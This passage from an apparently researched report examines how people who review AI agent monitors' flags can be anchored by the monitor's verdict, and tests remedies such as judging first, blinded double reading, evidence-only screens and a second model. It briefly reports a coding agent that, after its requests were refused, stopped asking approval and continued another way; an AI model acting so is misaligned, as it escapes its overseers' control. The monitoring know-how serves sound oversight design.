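Organisations can use software to count how often their reviewers override the machine, without interviewing them. But the rate depends heavily on which alerts the reviewers receive. In the data that Chen and colleagues used for their later tests, analysts dismissed 84 of 150 phishing alerts (56%) and 145 of 150 alerts of another type (97%). The second type may have produced more false alarms, so the analysts weren't necessarily more sceptical about it. If phishing alerts became a larger share of the total, the company's overall override rate would fall even if the analysts judged every case as before.

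A filter has a similar effect. In the earlier model with invented numbers, an independent reviewer receives 198 false flags and 90 true ones and overrides about 60% of the total. Suppose a second model now discards 150 of the false flags before the reviewer sees them. If the reviewer judges the remaining 138 flags as well as before, the override rate drops to

(0.8 × 48 + 0.15 × 90) / 138 = 38%.

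The rate would also drop to 38% if there were no filter and the reviewer started accepting 37% of the flags without examining them. An organisation that tracked only this rate couldn't tell whether its filter had improved or its review had worsened.

The call workers' record is more informative because the fault in the scoring tool makes it possible to compare their response to mistaken labels with their response to mandatory labels overall. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, which alone could reflect good judgement or distrust of the tool. They overrode 43% of the mistaken ones, which is evidence that they could partly tell which labels were wrong. Most organisations have no such fault to use, so they would have to investigate a random sample of cases, including some that reviewers never saw, to find out which verdicts were wrong.

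Approval also depends on what agents ask for. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82% were more willing to approve actions in a closed-off environment.

Reviewers may also override a verdict for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. Call workers could screen out a high-risk family because of a recent investigation without doubting the score. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* asks agents to explain proposed deletions and prefers to carry out the justified ones personally. A log would record a rejected request, although the practitioner agreed with the action. The same person once refused several requests while using Codex to fix a fault. The agent then stopped requesting approval and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

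## Tests of ways to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

An override rate may not show whether reviewers think for themselves, but an organisation can change its procedure to make them do so. It can delay the monitor's assessment, hide it, replace it with evidence, present arguments against it, warn reviewers about it or add a second model. Researchers have tested versions of all these changes, though mostly on tasks very different from agent review, such as reading X-rays.

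### Judging first and seeing the monitor's view second

A company could show a developer the log upload and ask for a decision before revealing that the monitor had flagged it and why ("would leak credentials"). The developer would read the log without knowing what the monitor had found, and could change the decision after seeing the flag.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", a medical term for steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgement. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the most important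 ingredient and suggested replacing another. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
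|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI shown | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing designs, people recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost by seeing wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also relied less on correct advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% without them. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers of agents respond in the same way. If they did, the reviewers in the earlier numerical model would confirm about 32 fewer of the 198 false flags and release four or five more of the 90 harmful actions.

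Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so we can't attribute the result specifically to judging first, and a 30-second wait might work equally well.

They also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The difference in ratings looks fairly small in the group averages. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, which could be a chance difference, although they found the forcing designs more complex. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. Among those who enjoy it, the share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

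Professionals gained less from judging first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. A red triangle marked every finding that an AI rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% vs. 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% vs. 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

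The study also offers some evidence that a flag influences people beyond the information behind it. AI ratings of 59% and 60% carry almost the same information about an X-ray, but only the higher rating produced a triangle. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who judged the X-rays before seeing the triangles reported 25% and 40%. They hardly ever changed their answers afterwards, so their increase must come mainly from the X-rays themselves. The triangle probably explains most of the extra increase among radiologists who saw it from the start.

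The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This hurt their accuracy, because the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may therefore make reviewers anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay.

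Having the reviewer judge the action before seeing the monitor's reason also fails when the same clue, such as the name "build_tmp", misleads both the reviewer and the monitor. It would be better to ask the reviewer to record a fact before deciding, such as when someone last opened a file in the folder.

### Hiding the first verdict from the second examiner

A reviewer who never sees the monitor's verdict can't be swayed by it. The organisation can compare the two verdicts afterwards and decide what to do when they differ. Breast screening has used this arrangement on a large scale, with one person in the monitor's role and a second in the reviewer's.

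In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. Screening centres can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared readings with and without the decision hidden, using the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced the second reader only when it was a decision to recall, which is similar to a monitor's flag.

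English centres send disagreements between two readers to a third reader or a group. When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, there were about two more disagreements per 1,000 women, but about two fewer recalls per 1,000 after the centres settled them. Readers found about as many cancers either way, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the second reader could see the first decision.

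Centres chose whether to hide the first reader's decision from the second, so other differences between centres may explain part of this result. First readers had no earlier decision to follow, but they also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decision.

A Dutch study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), had a stronger design. It followed 87,487 screenings in a programme that switched every month between hiding the first radiologist's decision from the second and showing it. The programme referred every woman on whom the two radiologists disagreed. Cooper and colleagues report that it caught 83% of cancers when it hid the first decision and 76% when it didn't. When it hid the decision, it also referred about five more women per 1,000, most of whom did not have cancer.

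How an organisation settles disagreements matters as much as whether it hides the verdict. In a follow-up that Cooper and colleagues summarise, a third radiologist looked back at the Dutch disagreements. When readers couldn't see each other's decisions, letting that radiologist decide would have reduced the share of cancers caught to 76%, the same share as when readers could see each other's decisions and the programme referred every disagreement.

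The Dutch rule would work for the deletion of "build_tmp", which the monitor had cleared. If a reviewer who didn't know about the clearance looked inside the folder and objected, the organisation would stop the deletion. But the rule would make review of the log upload pointless, because the monitor's flag would block the upload even after the reviewer had found the placeholder keys in the setup guide. To release wrongly flagged actions, the organisation must get a third opinion or let the reviewer overrule the monitor.

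Getting a third opinion to settle each disagreement between reviewer and monitor takes time. In the numerical model, an independent reviewer disagrees with the monitor on about 172 of 288 flags, while a reviewer who accepts half of the monitor's verdicts without examining them disagrees on about 86. If an organisation made the second reviewer independent by hiding the verdict, it would have twice as many disagreements to settle, and it might mistake the increase for a decline in the quality of its reviews.

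Having someone examine every cleared action as well would take far more work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 99,013 Dutch screenings, a second reader who couldn't see the first decision added 82 cancers, or one for about every 1,200 readings, and 530 false alarms. The model gives a similar number of reviews per catch. A reviewer who examined all 9,712 cleared actions would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful ones and, if they wrongly suspected 5% of the harmless ones, would object to about 485 of those.

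There is less evidence from fingerprint work. Forensic laboratories have a second examiner verify an identification, and in blind verification the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's conclusion. According to *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a talk about one reliability study, examiners who followed the regular verification process caught every false identification given to them. Blinding could not have improved on that result, though examiners may be more careful in a study than in routine work.

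A fresh look also can't remove mistakes that come from the evidence itself. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints again repeated none of their four false identifications but 30% of their wrong exclusions (judgements that matching prints came from different people). A folder with a misleading name could similarly deceive one reviewer after another.

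### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

A company could show reviewers where to look instead of hiding all of the monitor's work. For the log upload, the screen would highlight the two strings that look like keys and name the recipient, without calling the upload a leak. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people who saw only the evidence did better than unaided people when the AI was right and about as well when it was wrong. The consent ledger also left out any verdict. A review of about 50 papers on overreliance (Microsoft, 2024) includes explanations designed to help people verify an answer among the promising remedies.

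In those experiments, people saw every case, but a reviewer of agents often sees only the cases that the monitor has flagged. Reviewers then know the verdict as soon as they receive a case, even if the screen doesn't show it. When their agent stops, for example, developers know that the upload was flagged.

If the organisation in the numerical model mixed 288 randomly chosen cleared actions into the queue with its 288 flags, a reviewer could no longer tell from a case's arrival whether the monitor had flagged it. The screen would have to highlight something in the cleared cases too, or the highlighting would reveal the flags. The added cases would double the reviewer's work and contain only about 0.3 harmful actions on average. Adding just 72 cleared actions would take less work, but four out of five cases would still be flags, and reviewers would soon notice.

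An organisation could get more from the extra work by choosing cleared actions that the monitor almost flagged. These probably include more mistakes and look more like the flagged cases. Some of the added cases should still be random, because this selection would miss the deletion of "build_tmp" if the monitor had been confident in clearing it.

Withholding the monitor's verdict also deprives reviewers of useful evidence when the monitor is usually right. The organisation can reduce this loss by comparing the verdict with the reviewer's decision afterwards and sending disagreements to someone else.

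Evidence can also mislead people, since the two highlighted lines don't show that the strings are placeholders. The screen would be more useful if it also listed what the monitor hadn't checked, such as whether the keys work. For the deletion, it could state that the monitor had read the folder's name but not its contents.

### Making the best case for the opposite verdict

A monitor could also show the reviewer a reason its own verdict might be wrong. The flag on the upload would come with a note that the strings might be dummy keys copied from a setup guide, and the decision to clear the deletion with a note that a service might still depend on the folder. This addresses the problem Koehler described, that people who temporarily accept a claim stop considering the alternatives.

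The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Microsoft reports that having an AI critique its own output helps reduce overreliance. But opposing arguments had little effect in the Google DeepMind experiment, where people may have ignored them. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, they led people to accept fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer right ones.

Opposing arguments can do more harm than good if they make the reviewer reject true and false flags alike more often. Suppose they lowered the reviewer's confirmation rate in the numerical model by ten percentage points for both kinds of flag. The reviewer would release about 20 more harmless actions and 9 more harmful ones. The outcome would be worse if letting a harmful action through is more than about twice as bad as blocking a harmless one.

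A language model can argue against almost any verdict, so the mere existence of a counterargument does not help the reviewer judge the flag. "These may not be real keys" could appear beside every flag of this type, including those on real leaks, and reviewers would probably learn to skip it. "The same two strings appear in the hosting firm's public guide" is worth including because the reviewer can check it. However, a monitor that had found the guide would probably not have flagged the upload.

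The reviewer could write the counterargument instead. Buçinca and colleagues mention a forcing function from other fields that asks people to explicitly rule out an alternative. A review form might similarly ask what would make the upload harmless and how the reviewer checked for it. This takes longer than reading a counterargument, and a hurried reviewer can just type "nothing", but it doesn't depend on the monitor having the fact that would show the upload was harmless.

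### Warning reviewers about automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias. As Mitchell and colleagues describe the law, overseers should also be able to interpret, override and disregard the system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so Article 14 may never apply to a coding agent that frees disk space on a server.

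Making reviewers aware of the problem is a modest aim. The raters at Google DeepMind saw repeated warnings that the AI could be wrong, but when it was wrong they still did worse than unaided people. Every group saw the warnings, so the study can't rule out that they helped a little, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching clinicians about their biases did.

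A general warning such as "The monitor can make mistakes" looks the same beside right and wrong verdicts, so it gives the developer no reason to doubt the flag on the log file more than any other flag. A specific warning could do more. If the developer read that half of all flags on key-like strings had turned out to be false, they would know that opening the setup guide was worth a few minutes. To write such a warning, the company would first have to investigate a sample of old flags of that type.

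Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them so that their attention can recover. Rotation has an advantage over warnings because it doesn't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. However, their position paper doesn't test either measure on people who review agents.

### Adding a second model

A second model can check every verdict without tiring and costs much less than a person, but it can also be anchored. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using 441 messaging campaigns that people had labelled as compliant, drifting away from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to judge those 222 again.

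GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 mistakes when the prompt left out the earlier label, and 25 when the prompt included it. The paper's headline figure, that earlier verdicts blocked 48% of error corrections, comes from this drop. The prompt with the label also included an attempt number, so the label may not explain the whole drop. Telling the model only that it was looking at a revision made almost no difference.

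The researchers also attached invented wrong labels to the 219 campaigns that the classifier had judged correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76% to 68%. A second model that reads "cleared: temporary build files" before it judges the deletion might likewise miss a mistake it would otherwise catch.

An instruction to ignore the earlier label worked in some tests but not others. It prevented the fall in accuracy on the 219 campaigns. On the 222 mistakes, however, the model given this instruction corrected 50 when it saw the wrong label and 66 when it didn't. Asking the model to reason step by step led to 50 corrections with the label and 82 without it. The organisation controls what the second model reads, so deleting the first verdict is simpler and safer than telling the model to ignore it.

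Hiding the verdict doesn't solve the bigger problem that different models can make the same mistakes. With no earlier label and no special instructions, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the classifier in 146 of the 222 cases (66%), even though the two models came from different companies. A second monitor would be more useful if it had access to different information, such as the contents of the folder, but reading more material would also give a misleading agent more ways to influence it.

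The results may not apply directly to agents. In a separate test, eight models scored texts after seeing an irrelevant earlier score. The earlier score's effect varied widely between models and was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of task. Judging a command may be closer to reviewing code than to rating a story, but the test used only five pieces of code.

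A reviewer also should not see both models' verdicts before deciding, because the reviewer may then count the same evidence twice. The organisation could use disagreement between the models to choose which cases a person reviews, without telling that person which model objected.

### Urgent approvals and later reviews

Urgent approval can still prevent harm but holds up the agent's work, while later review leaves more time but comes after the action. The remedies therefore suit the two kinds of review differently:

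| Remedy | Main cost | Urgent approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | A recorded decision for each case, and some resistance to good advice | For rare or irreversible actions | Suitable |
| Hide the verdict | More disagreements to settle | Difficult, because a stopped agent reveals the flag | Suitable if the queue includes clears |
| Show evidence only | Loss of the verdict's information | Highlights help, but the stop still reveals the flag | Suitable |
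| Argue the other side | More to read, and fewer right verdicts accepted | One line that the user can check | For disputed cases |
| Warn reviewers | Very little | A specific error rate beside the flag | The same, with rotation |
| Add a second model | Computing, and disagreements to settle | Suitable if it doesn't see the first verdict | Suitable on the same condition |

Forcing steps are practical for urgent approvals only if people get few requests. A 30-second wait before each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's Codex snapshot would take six hours, but waiting only before the three that still reached the user would take a minute and a half. Mitchell and colleagues similarly call for friction only at strategic points. Before a deletion that nobody can undo, asking the user to look inside the folder would be a reasonable use of the 30 seconds.

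These steps can't help with actions that never reach the user. If the monitor clears the deletion of "build_tmp", nobody sees the form. Of the six remedies, only a second model with access to the folder could then stop the deletion in time, unless the company requires human approval for every deletion of a shared folder.

Later review allows time for the slower remedies. If Anthropic mixed 50 cleared transcripts in with the 50 or so flagged ones that people read each week, and had two people read each transcript without seeing any verdict, it would need about 150 more readings a week. A company could start with a smaller trial that plants some wrong verdicts and compares reviewers who judge before seeing the verdict with reviewers who use the ordinary screen. It should count the correct flags that reviewers override as well as the false ones they confirm, because the radiologists who judged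 first resisted the AI even when it was right.
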